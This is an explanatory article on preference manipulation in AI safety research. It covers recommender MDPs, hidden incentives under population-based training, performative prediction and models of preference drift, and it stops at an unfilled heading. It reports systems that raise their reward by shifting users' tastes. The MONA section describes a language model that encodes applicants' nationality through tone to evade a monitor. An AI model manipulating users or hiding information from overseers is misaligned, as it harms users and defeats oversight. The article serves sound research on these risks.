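# Preference manipulation in formal AI safety research: what the models capture and whether they reach the hard problems

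## How an AI system can gain by changing what people want

In AI research, preference manipulation is objectionable influence by an AI system on what a person wants. Definitions differ on whether the influence is objectionable because it is hidden, does harm or bypasses the person's own judgement. The concern covers any system whose score depends on how people respond to it. A recommender system, which picks the posts or videos in a feed, may be scored on clicks, and a chat assistant may learn from the approval of users and paid raters. Such systems can score well by finding out what people like and supplying it, but also by changing what people like. Since about 2019, machine-learning researchers have built formal models of that possibility, simulated it and proposed ways to remove the incentive to change preferences.

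### A feed with two posts

An invented example shows where the incentive comes from. In each of two rounds, a feed shows a user either a moderate post or a provocative one, and it scores a point for every click. At first, the user clicks a moderate post with probability 0.5 and a provocative one with probability 0.4. Seeing a moderate post doesn't change these probabilities. Seeing a provocative post, even without clicking it, raises the probability for provocative posts to 0.9 and lowers the probability for moderate posts to 0.3.

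| Round 1 | Round 2 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| moderate | moderate | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| moderate | provocative | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| provocative | moderate | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| provocative | provocative | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 |

A system that counts only the next click shows the moderate post in both rounds, because the user clicks on it with probability 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the provocative post. This gives 1.0 expected clicks in total. A system that counts both rounds shows the provocative post twice, for 1.3 expected clicks. It accepts 0.1 fewer expected clicks in the first round because the provocative post makes the user more likely to click in the second. The designers asked only for clicks, but the system gets more of them over two rounds by making the user angrier.

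Researchers usually write such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step choice. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the usual definition: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) for the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). In the feed, the state is the user's condition, unshifted or shifted, and the action is the choice of post. The transition function moves the user to "shifted" after a provocative post and keeps them there. The reward is one point per click, which averages out at the click probabilities above. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always show the moderate post", and the system looks for the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards over H steps:

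E_π [ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

The number H is the optimization horizon. A myopic system has a horizon of one step.

We can solve a small MDP by working backwards. In the last round, the best post for an unshifted user is the moderate one, worth 0.5, and the best post for a shifted user is the provocative one, worth 0.9. A post in round one is worth its own click probability plus the last-round value of the user's resulting state. The moderate post is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and the provocative post is worth 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. The user's state of mind matters in this calculation only because it affects later clicks.

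The longer the horizon, the less influence a system needs to gain from changing what its user wants. Suppose the shift raises the click rate on provocative posts to some value q instead of 0.9. Over H rounds, showing only provocative posts beats showing only moderate ones whenever q is above 0.5 + 0.1/(H − 1). With two rounds, q has to exceed 0.6. With eleven, it only has to exceed 0.51, so the system can gain even from a small shift. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) make a similar qualitative point in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They argue that a recommender cannot addict anyone in a single step, but a capable one that optimizes over many steps could work towards it. They add that a system with little power over people will probably have little incentive to change them.

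Myopia removes only the system's reason to accept a worse first round for the sake of a changed user in the second. If the user had initially clicked the provocative post with probability 0.6, the myopic system would have shown it too, and shifted the user as a by-product. When a user arrives already shifted, both systems serve provocative posts, because a click probability of 0.9 is better than 0.3. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) describe recommenders as traditionally myopic, with a growing trend towards optimizing long-term engagement. They also cite simulations in which myopic recommenders moved users in systematically undesirable ways.

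### Where the usual methods hold preferences fixed

Clicks are a crude proxy for what people want. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on human preferences, have better proxies, but most of these still treat a person's preferences as fixed throughout the process.

Reward learning replaces the hand-written reward function with one that a program infers from a person's choices, ratings or demonstrations. Designers then train a system to maximize the inferred function. Carroll and colleagues noted in the 2024 paper that, on one reading, this procedure applies the person's evaluations at the moment of learning to every later step. Their example is a therapy chatbot that learns a reward function from a user named Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, training over long simulated conversations rewards the chatbot for encouraging those patterns,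 even if he would have come to question them on his own.

The two-post feed behaves the same way under reward learning. At the unshifted user's click rates, two provocative posts are worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and two moderate posts are worth 1.0, so a system with those rewards leaves the user alone. If the designers had instead learned the rewards from a user who had already shifted, the system would always value provocative posts at 0.9 and would have no reason to let that user drift back. Click-counting feeds score each post by the user's reaction at the time, even if the feed has already changed that user. The symbol R in the MDP can stand for any of these rewards, and the notation doesn't force a designer to choose between them. Carroll and colleagues propose a dynamic reward MDP, in which the person's reward function can change from step to step, so that designers have to make the choice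 explicitly.

Developers of chat assistants rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate an assistant's outputs, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A single reward model, fitted to the judgements of particular raters at a particular time, then represents what people want in all later conversations. It records whether raters approved but not why. Carroll and colleagues suggest in the 2023 paper on manipulation that raters may approve of wrong answers because they are written in an authoritative tone. If raters' standards changed as they read more of the assistant's output, a reward model refitted to their newer ratings would reflect the new standards but not the assistant's part in changing them.

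In assistance games, by contrast, the machine does not know the reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced the original version, a game between a human and a robot with identical payoffs R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human observes θ. The robot begins with a probability distribution over possible values of θ and updates it as it watches the human act. Because both players receive the same reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the paper's authors, gave an example in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. A robot that naively copied a person's morning routine would wash its own face and try to drink coffee, while a robot playing the game well would have the coffee ready while the person washed.

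The 2016 paper defines the preference parameter θ as "static" and separate from the changing state of the world, so no action by the robot can alter it. A robot that plays this game therefore has no reason to manipulate preferences and no way to notice if it has done so. If the robot runs the two-post feed, with θ as the user's taste in posts, and clicks on provocative posts rise from 0.4 to 0.9, it can only attribute the rise to chance or to a taste the user had all along. The designers could add the user's mood to the state of the world. Carroll and colleagues considered the equivalent change for MDPs in 2024 and found that it does not resolve the main difficulty, since someone must still decide which of the person's evaluations should count.

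When Filan asked how realistic the assumption was, Hadfield-Menell answered that if θ stands for a person's deeper welfare, it may well be static, but it is doubtful that the person knows it from the start. If θ is closer to how someone feels from day to day, he said, calling it static is "just wrong". A later game that he worked on, the assistive multi-armed bandit, drops the assumption that people know their own preferences. In it, the person learns what they like by trying things, as someone who had never tasted tea or coffee would have to. This is more realistic, but learning one's preferences is different from having an AI change them.

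### Russell's account of click-maximizing feeds

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Hadfield-Menell's co-author and doctoral adviser, had by then brought the worry about feeds to general readers in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argues that a social media algorithm designed to maximize click-through, the probability that the user clicks on the items shown, does better by changing the user's preferences than by only learning them. The changes make the user more predictable, so the algorithm can show items the user will reliably click. He says people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, so the algorithm gains by pushing users towards extremes. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences and the end of the European Union and NATO as a possible one, and notes that the algorithms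 responsible were not particularly intelligent.

The two-post feed illustrates most of this argument. Before the shift, the best guess about whether the user will click is right at most six times in ten. Afterwards, a guess about the provocative post is right nine times in ten. But predictability alone does not benefit the platform, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable and worth nothing to it. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues has a safer version of the argument, which needs no premise about politics. In that version, some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, either because more content exists for them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than lukewarm ones.

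Russell's argument also depends on the algorithm's horizon, which the passage leaves open. An algorithm that maximizes the probability of a click on each item separately is the one-round feed, which showed the moderate post. To get Russell's result, the algorithm has to plan ahead, or some process around it has to have the same effect. Engineers might unintentionally create that effect by repeatedly retraining and tuning a short-sighted system and keeping whichever version earns most over a longer period, a possibility that Carroll and colleagues raise in the 2023 paper. The gain from changing users could also be negligible compared with the gain from showing them what they already like. Russell wrote as if the damage had already happened, but three years later, in the 2022 paper, he and his co-authors acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences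 occurs in practice.

Russell traced the problem to the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimize. He proposed machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Assistance games formalize this proposal, but in the basic version the human's objective stays fixed. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) lists the plasticity of human preferences among the open problems of his own approach. He asks whether a machine should help a person as they are in 2022, as they will be in 2035, or some average of the two, and notes that a machine might gradually mold someone's preferences in ways that make them easier to satisfy. He observes that culture and propaganda already do this to people on behalf of those in power.

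### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Suppose we replace the moderate post with celebrity gossip and the provocative one with a short statistics lesson, and keep every number the same. The user is less keen on the lesson at first, but comes to like the subject and afterwards clicks on lessons nine times in ten. The two-round system still shows the lesson twice, for the same reason as before. Few people would complain about this, yet the MDP is the same in both cases.

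Influence is any change that a system causes in a person's preferences, beliefs, moods or behaviour. A system has an influence incentive when such a change would raise its score. Preference manipulation is a narrower term, and researchers disagree about what distinguishes it from other influence. Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger (2023) sort the existing definitions by four criteria: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

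On their account, an incentive exists if the behaviour would increase the reward the system receives in training. An incentive is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for manipulation. A two-round feed that never happened to show two provocative posts in a row during training has the incentive but does not manipulate. A system with random settings could, by an unlikely chance, manipulate someone without any incentive to do so. They still expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, so incentives are the sensible thing to change.

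Intent is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident, and the authors state that it implies nothing about a machine's mind or moral status. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One test they review, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, roughly requires that the system performed the action, had an alternative, and chose something at least as good as any alternative by its own model of the world and its own utility function. The two-round feed passes because it could have shown the moderate post first, but expected 1.3 clicks from starting with the provocative post and 1.0 from starting with the moderate one. A one-round feed that shows the provocative post once, as a random experiment, fails because it expected 0.4 clicks from that post and 0.5 from the moderate one. The test is easy to apply here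 because the whole model fits in a small table. Language models and many reinforcement-learning agents have no such table, and the authors found no consensus on how to measure intent in them.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is mainly what distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. People who know about the influence are persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. Manipulation requires at least some ignorance, though the paper leaves open how much, and whether it must concern the system's existence, its training, or the way it decides. For example, most people who use a feed know that software picks the posts, but far fewer could say whether it plans one round ahead or a hundred.

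Some writers treat concealment as central to manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire in particular cases. Open influence does not always appeal to reason either. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic warnings about smoking, which may influence smokers without telling them anything new, yet most people would hesitate to call them manipulative.

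Harm is the hardest of the four to define. One definition that Carroll and colleagues cite counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off on balance without it, which requires judging what would have happened otherwise. Comparing people with their earlier selves is not enough, because people change anyway, often for the better. When preferences shift, the user may also judge the same feed in opposite ways before and after the change. Some researchers avoid the question by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more, because the program's whole purpose is to change what pupils believe. A person can also ask to be influenced, as when someone wants a recommender to get them interested in mathematics.

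Arithmetic is enough to show that the two-round feed meets the criteria of incentive and intent. Whether it is covert depends on what the user knows, and whether it does harm depends on which version of the user judges it, but the MDP specifies neither. Incentives are therefore much the easiest of the four criteria to prove theorems about.

### The charge against academic safety research

Critics of academic AI safety say that it took up tractable problems and left the hard ones alone. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that some of the motivation behind the 2016 assistance-game paper was not the kind of thing that could have passed peer review in 2015. Preference manipulation is a good test of this criticism because work on it did pass peer review, using models about as simple as the two-post feed, and because the question of which version of a changing person a machine should serve is clearly hard.

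## Learning systems that change their own data: auto-induced distributional shift

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that engineers might undo a recommender's short-sightedness by repeatedly tuning it and keeping the most successful versions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had already found in experiments, reported in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), that a short-sighted learner often stops being short-sighted under that kind of selection. An earlier workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, also described the effect.

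### Two ways to get more predictable users

The 2020 paper starts with a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its accuracy by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. A distributional shift is any change over time in the data a system receives, such as when snow falls and a model has learned to predict car crashes only from summer data. Krueger and colleagues coined the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for a shift that the system's own predictions or behaviour cause. Supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict labels from examples, usually assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. That assumption rules out ADS, but it fails in a live feed as soon as the posts affect the people who read them.

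If x is a user and y is the article the user clicks, covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of people who use the system. For example, a news outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive away moderate ones. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), what a given user wants to read. Krueger and colleagues cite experiments in which seeing a fake news story once made people more likely to believe it, and they presume that interest in such stories also rises.

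The two-post feed had only concept shift, because its one user never left. Suppose a platform's predictions are right 90% of the time for half its users and 60% of the time for the other half, for an overall accuracy of 75%. If its recommendations drive away the second half, accuracy rises to 90%, although nobody's tastes have changed and the platform predicts no individual better than before. Accuracy rises in both examples, but only concept shift can be preference manipulation.

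ADS can also be desirable. A system that warns drivers of imminent collisions is meant to make its own predictions false. Krueger and colleagues call a shift undesirable when it departs from the designers' goal, as when a news recommender meant to predict its existing users' interests replaces those users with others.

### Present, revealed and pursued

In the paper's terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. For example, fitting a model to the test answers would improve its test score, but researchers hide this incentive by keeping those answers out of training. A learner pursues an incentive if it adopts the behaviour that would improve its performance.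 It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the task is too hard, there is too little data or another incentive is stronger.

Hiding a recommender's incentive to change users' preferences does not forbid it from changing them. The paper argues that this is often better than giving the recommender an incentive to keep preferences as they are, since people also change their minds because of good arguments. It warns, however, that engineers may be relying on incentives staying hidden without knowing it, so a seemingly harmless change to the training procedure could reveal one.

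If a learner does not manipulate its users, an observer cannot easily tell whether the incentive to do so is hidden from it or too difficult to exploit. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that any learner to which the incentive is revealed should pursue it. They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code.

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two targets each round and receives no inputs. The second target always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first also has mean 0, but its variance is σ² in one state of the environment and 0 in the other. The next round is in the zero-variance state if and only if the learner's second prediction is above 0.5. The loss is squared error, so the best prediction for the current round is always 0 for both targets.

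When a target has mean 0 and variance v, predicting c gives an expected squared error of v + c². A learner that predicts 0 for both targets therefore expects an error of σ² on the first and 1 on the second. Moving the second prediction to just above 0.5 raises the expected error on that target to about 1.25, but it makes the first target exactly 0 in the next round, which removes the error of σ². The move therefore lowers the total error over the two rounds whenever σ² exceeds 0.25. With σ² = 1, predicting zeros gives an expected error of 2 per round, while keeping the second prediction just above 0.5 gives about 1.25 in each round after the first, all of it from the second target.

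The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did in the last round:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Always defecting earns −1/2 a round, always cooperating earns 0, and alternating the two averages −1/4. The designers set the discount factor, the weight on future rewards, to zero, which should make the agent defect every time. Defecting therefore passes the test. An agent that cooperates has given up reward now to put itself in a better state later, as the two-round feed did when it showed the provocative post first.

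### How an outer loop brings foresight back

Plain learners almost always passed both tests. The plain learner in the supervised test was gradient descent, which adjusts each prediction after every round to reduce that round's error, without accounting for how today's prediction affects tomorrow's targets. In the other test, it was REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when it has earned a high reward.

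Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second optimization process that evaluates the learners and adjusts them. They mainly used population-based training, an existing tuning method that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but with large populations and short intervals, the learners now often failed both tests, making second predictions well above zero and cooperating with their past selves.

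Part of the explanation is a longer horizon. An outer loop that scores a learner over several rounds optimizes over those rounds, even if the learner inside it cannot. When the outer loop was REINFORCE and its reward was the sum of rewards over the last T rounds, cooperation appeared only if T was greater than one.

Population-based training also produced cooperation at T = 1, when the outer loop used a single round's reward. The proposed explanation is that an agent cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and so is in the better state. The outer loop copies agents with high rewards, regardless of whether the reward came from the current action or from the state left by earlier actions.

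The paper illustrates this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop replaces a second agent with a copy of it. In the next round, the new defector earns 1/2 because the previous action in its environment was cooperation, but the original defector drops to −1/2. One round later, both defectors earn −1/2 because both defected in the previous round, while the three cooperators still earn 0. From then on, the loop replaces defectors with copies of cooperators, and after a few more rounds all five agents cooperate again.

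Myopia can also break down without an outer loop. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, keeps an average of the rewards each action has earned and usually picks the action with the higher average. The version tested acted at random one time in ten and had a discount factor of zero. If the two rows of the payoff table came up equally often, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the algorithm would defect. But its own actions determine the row. During a run of cooperation, a random defection earns 1/2 and makes defecting look better. The algorithm then defects repeatedly, earning −1/2 each time, until the average for defecting falls and it goes back to cooperating.

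In 3 of the 5 runs shown in the main text, the algorithm settled on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. In the full set, it failed in 10 of 30 runs, and the failures persisted when the authors extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 rounds. However, the authors had given the agent one artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −1/2 and begun the game as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The Q-learning result shows that a zero discount factor does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it does not indicate how often non-myopic behaviour would arise in ordinary use.

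### Context swapping and the simulated news site

The proposed remedy, context swapping, runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to a different copy after each round. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates still loses 1/2 point, but the extra point in the next round goes to whichever agent arrives next. Population-based training ranks agents against one another, so cooperating now lowers an agent's own score and raises a competitor's. If there are more copies than rounds between two outer-loop steps, no agent returns to a copy in time to benefit.

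In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners. Cooperation persisted in some small populations with very short intervals between outer-loop steps, reaching 20% with ten learners and a step after every round. Swapping also prevented Q-learning from cooperating more than half the time in any run.

The third experiment simulates a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. In each round, the program draws a user type, and more loyal types are more likely to be drawn. The recommender, a small neural network that learns to predict which article the user will choose, puts one article type in the top position. The user then clicks an article according to their interests. Afterwards, the user type's loyalty rises or falls in proportion to its interest in the top article, which produces covariate shift. Its interest in that kind of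 article always goes up a little, which produces concept shift.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training, which copied the most accurate recommenders every ten rounds. With it, accuracy improved faster, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred rounds, typically only one type of user was left. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than plain training did, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive that population-based training had revealed.

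The paper calls this environment an extremely crude representation of reality. Its rules include the shift, so the simulation cannot show that real feeds change their users. It does show that the amount of change depends on how engineers select among recommenders, even when the measure of accuracy stays the same. This result held only when the user types began about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

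Context swapping did not work here. The copies of the site start with identical users but become different over time, so the best article to recommend in one copy may be wrong in another. Swapping slowed learning in the plain recommenders and did not noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training. A real platform would face the same obstacle, since its user groups are not interchangeable.

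### Later work on short-sighted training

Engineers who tune models usually regard short-sighted selection as a defect. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) criticizes the standard method for discarding settings that would have done better in the long run, and adds sub-populations judged on longer-term performance. The method aims to improve training and has no users to influence. In a system that changes its own data, however, selecting for long-run performance could also favour learners that sacrifice accuracy now to make users easier to predict later.

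Others have tried to make myopia useful for tasks that take more than one step. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) train an agent on each step's reward alone, but include in that reward an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Because the foresight comes from the overseer, the agent should learn only those long plans that make sense to the overseer. They prove that such an agent gains nothing in training from influencing later states and rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to influence all of them.

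In one experiment, a language model first rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, for instance by describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A model trained one step at a time did not learn to do this.

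The next experiment replaced the overseer's judgement with a substitute that seemed sensible. For each summary, a frozen copy of the decision model finished the task, and its result served as the approval. The summary-writing model again learned to encode nationality. Training still looked only one step ahead, but the reward for that step now reflected real consequences. Population-based training at T = 1 failed in a similar way, because a single round's reward included the effects of earlier actions.

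Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address misbehaviour that earns reward within one step. An answer that flatters the user can earn a high rating immediately, and an agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. Their guarantee also covers only what training rewards, so a model could pursue long-term influence for other reasons.

### Performative prediction

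*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), from the same year as Krueger and colleagues' paper, studies the feedback loop as a problem in statistics. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper also lists recommendations that shape preferences as an example.

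Ordinary supervised learning looks for model parameters θ that give the lowest average loss ℓ on data from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The quantity to minimize is then the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} [ ℓ(Z; θ) ]

Here θ appears twice, because the model both makes the predictions and helps to produce the data. This gives two different ideas of a good model. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that it brings about itself:

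θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_PS)} [ ℓ(Z; θ) ]

Retraining a performatively stable model on the data it produces would return the same model. A performatively optimal model, θ_PO, has the lowest performative risk of all models, where each model's risk is measured on the data that model would produce.

The paper's example is a biased coin, but we can read it as a feed with two kinds of user, fans of a topic (X = +1) and everyone else (X = −1). A user clicks with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, and the model predicts that this probability is 1/2 + θX. Here μ measures how much the groups' tastes differ at the start, and ε measures how strongly a prediction moves the users. The loss is squared error. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2, and the platform begins by predicting 0.5 for everyone.

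Fans initially click with probability 0.7, so the first retrained model has θ = 0.2 and predicts 0.7 for them. Deploying it raises their click probability to 0.74. The next model predicts 0.74, which raises the probability to 0.748. Retraining converges to θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, while the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3.

| Model | Prediction for fans | Fans' actual click probability | Performative risk |
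|---|---|---|---|
| First retrained model, θ = 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| Stable model, θ = 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal model, θ = 1/3 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The stable model predicts fans' click rate exactly, but fans click more than they did before the platform made any predictions, as a by-product of retraining. The optimal model overestimates their interest, but its total error is lower because the exaggerated prediction pushes fans closer to always clicking and other users closer to never clicking. As in Russell's argument about click-maximizing feeds, the platform gains by making people more predictable.

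The supervised unit test fits the same scheme. Predicting 0 for both targets is stable, since retraining on the resulting data gives 0 again. If σ² is greater than 0.25, long-run loss is lowest when the second prediction is just above 0.5. Plain learners settled at the stable point, while population-based training pushed learners towards the optimum.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, separate the two effects. If φ is the model now in use and θ its replacement, then:

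PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ]

The first term is the new model's loss on today's users, and lowering it is ordinary learning. The bracket, called steering in the paper, is the change in loss from moving the users. In the example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the loss on today's users by 0.0069, and steering then lowers the loss by 0.0111.

Which term a platform reduces depends on how its engineers choose models. Training on past data reduces only the first term, as *Performative Power* (2022) points out, while choosing between recommenders by randomized experiments, such as A/B tests, accounts for both. An A/B test compares models by what users do after exposure to them, so it works like the outer loops in the unit tests if it runs long enough for users to change.

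### What stability guarantees

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and if small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. Strongly convex means roughly that the function curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Without these conditions, retraining can fail to converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts more than 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1. The optimal prediction is 0.5, but no stable model exists.

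Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by letting a platform choose at random among several models. They prove that if an algorithm's average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, a random mixture of the models it produced is approximately stable, however people respond. In the alternating example, an equal mixture of 0.5 and 0.51 is enough. Outcomes are then 1 and 0 equally often, and the mixture's average squared error is about 0.255, compared with 0.25 for the best single prediction on the same data.

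The authors conclude that common methods such as gradient descent tend to prevent runaway feedback loops. This gives users limited protection, because a stable model fits the people it has helped to create, however they have changed along the way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since nothing in the data contradicts the model. Good accuracy doesn't show that a model leaves people unchanged either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

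Other researchers aim for the optimum, which is harder to identify because data collected under one model do not show how people would have responded to another. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) estimates how each deployed model changes the data and uses that estimate in the next update. This is an improvement when the goal is fewer collisions, but when the goal is clicks, the same calculation finds the way of steering people that produces the most clicks. The performative risk contains no term for whether they would object.

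The basic framework also leaves out lasting change. D(θ) depends only on the model in use, so deploying the same model twice yields the same data. Users therefore return to their old behaviour when the platform restores the old model, whereas the user in the two-post feed stayed shifted. Researchers have since developed stateful versions, in which the data depend on every model deployed so far, and Farina and Perdomo extend their result to these.

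These results don't measure how large the steering term is on an actual platform. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, which is the largest average change in users' data that any of a platform's available actions could cause. A platform with no performative power can learn but not steer, and in a simple model, competition between two firms with identical services reduces performative power to zero. For online search, they cite an experiment with a browser extension in which consistently ranking the top result lower could distort as much as 66% of its traffic. They combine this with assumed figures for how people reach a shopping site and estimate that Google could influence about 30% of the traffic to a competitor. That estimate covers where people click while the ranking is in place, not whether the ranking changes what they want afterwards.

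## Recommender systems that shift user preferences: simulations and field evidence

To study lasting changes in what people want, researchers need a rule for how each recommendation alters the user. Some write the rule by hand and work out its consequences, while others train a program to infer it from records of what users chose.

### Users who drift towards what they watch

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's tastes at time t as an arrow p_t of length one, and each item in the catalogue as another such arrow, q. The directions might stand for mixtures of film genres. The user's affinity for an item is the product p_tᵀq, which equals the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Many recommenders already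 predict ratings or viewing time like this, but they treat p as fixed. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, showing the user an item q_t changes p:

p_{t+1} ∝ p_t + η (p_tᵀq_t) q_t

The symbol ∝ means we rescale the result to length one, and η sets how strongly a single item affects the user. Users move towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

Each update multiplies the part of p that points along q by 1 + η and leaves the rest unchanged, so the tangent of the angle between user and item is divided by 1 + η. A user who starts 60 degrees away from an item has an affinity of 0.5 for it. If η is 0.1, the affinity rises to 0.83 after ten showings of that item and is above 0.99 after thirty.

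Maximizing affinity is therefore very easy. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a recommender can pick any item less than 90 degrees from the user's tastes and show it forever, and its total loss compared with a perfect match in every round will stay below a fixed limit. Unlike the two-round feed, this recommender doesn't plan ahead and needs very little information about the user, because the user's tastes move toward the item it keeps showing.

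If every user is shown the item closest to their initial tastes, each user's tastes converge to that item, so the population ends up with at most as many distinct tastes as there are items in the catalogue. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. In earlier models with the same rule for how preferences change, everyone saw the same content and the population split into two opposite camps. Personalization prevents that split, but people who start near the same item lose the differences between them.

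To discourage drift, the authors replace affinity with a different score, p_tᵀp_0, which is highest when the user's current tastes match their initial ones. Repeating the closest item does badly on this score, because the user moves to the item and stays there. Their solution is to show a random mixture of items whose pulls balance. If item q_i appears with probability α_i, the user's tastes settle in the direction that the following matrix stretches most, known as its dominant eigenvector:

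M = α_1 q_1q_1ᵀ + α_2 q_2q_2ᵀ + … + α_N q_Nq_Nᵀ

If the nearest items lie 30 degrees to either side of the user and the recommender shows each half the time, M scales the user's own direction by 0.75 and the perpendicular direction by 0.25, so the user stays roughly in place. If the items lay 60 degrees to either side, the two factors would swap, and the same mixture would eventually move the user to one side. The method therefore needs a catalogue with enough items close to what the user already likes.

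The proof also assumes that people become less sensitive to each new item over time. With constant sensitivity, their tastes never fully settle. The recommender must also know the user's initial tastes, which it can only learn by showing items that change them. Dean and Morgenstern show that noise-free ratings of a sufficiently varied set of items can in principle reveal those initial tastes, but they leave noisy ratings to later work.

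All of this follows from a rule they borrowed from research on opinion polarization and did not fit to real users. They cite evidence that people soon tire of very similar recommendations, which would push tastes the other way. Their score also counts any new taste as a loss, even one the user is glad to have acquired.

### An agent that learned to polarize its users

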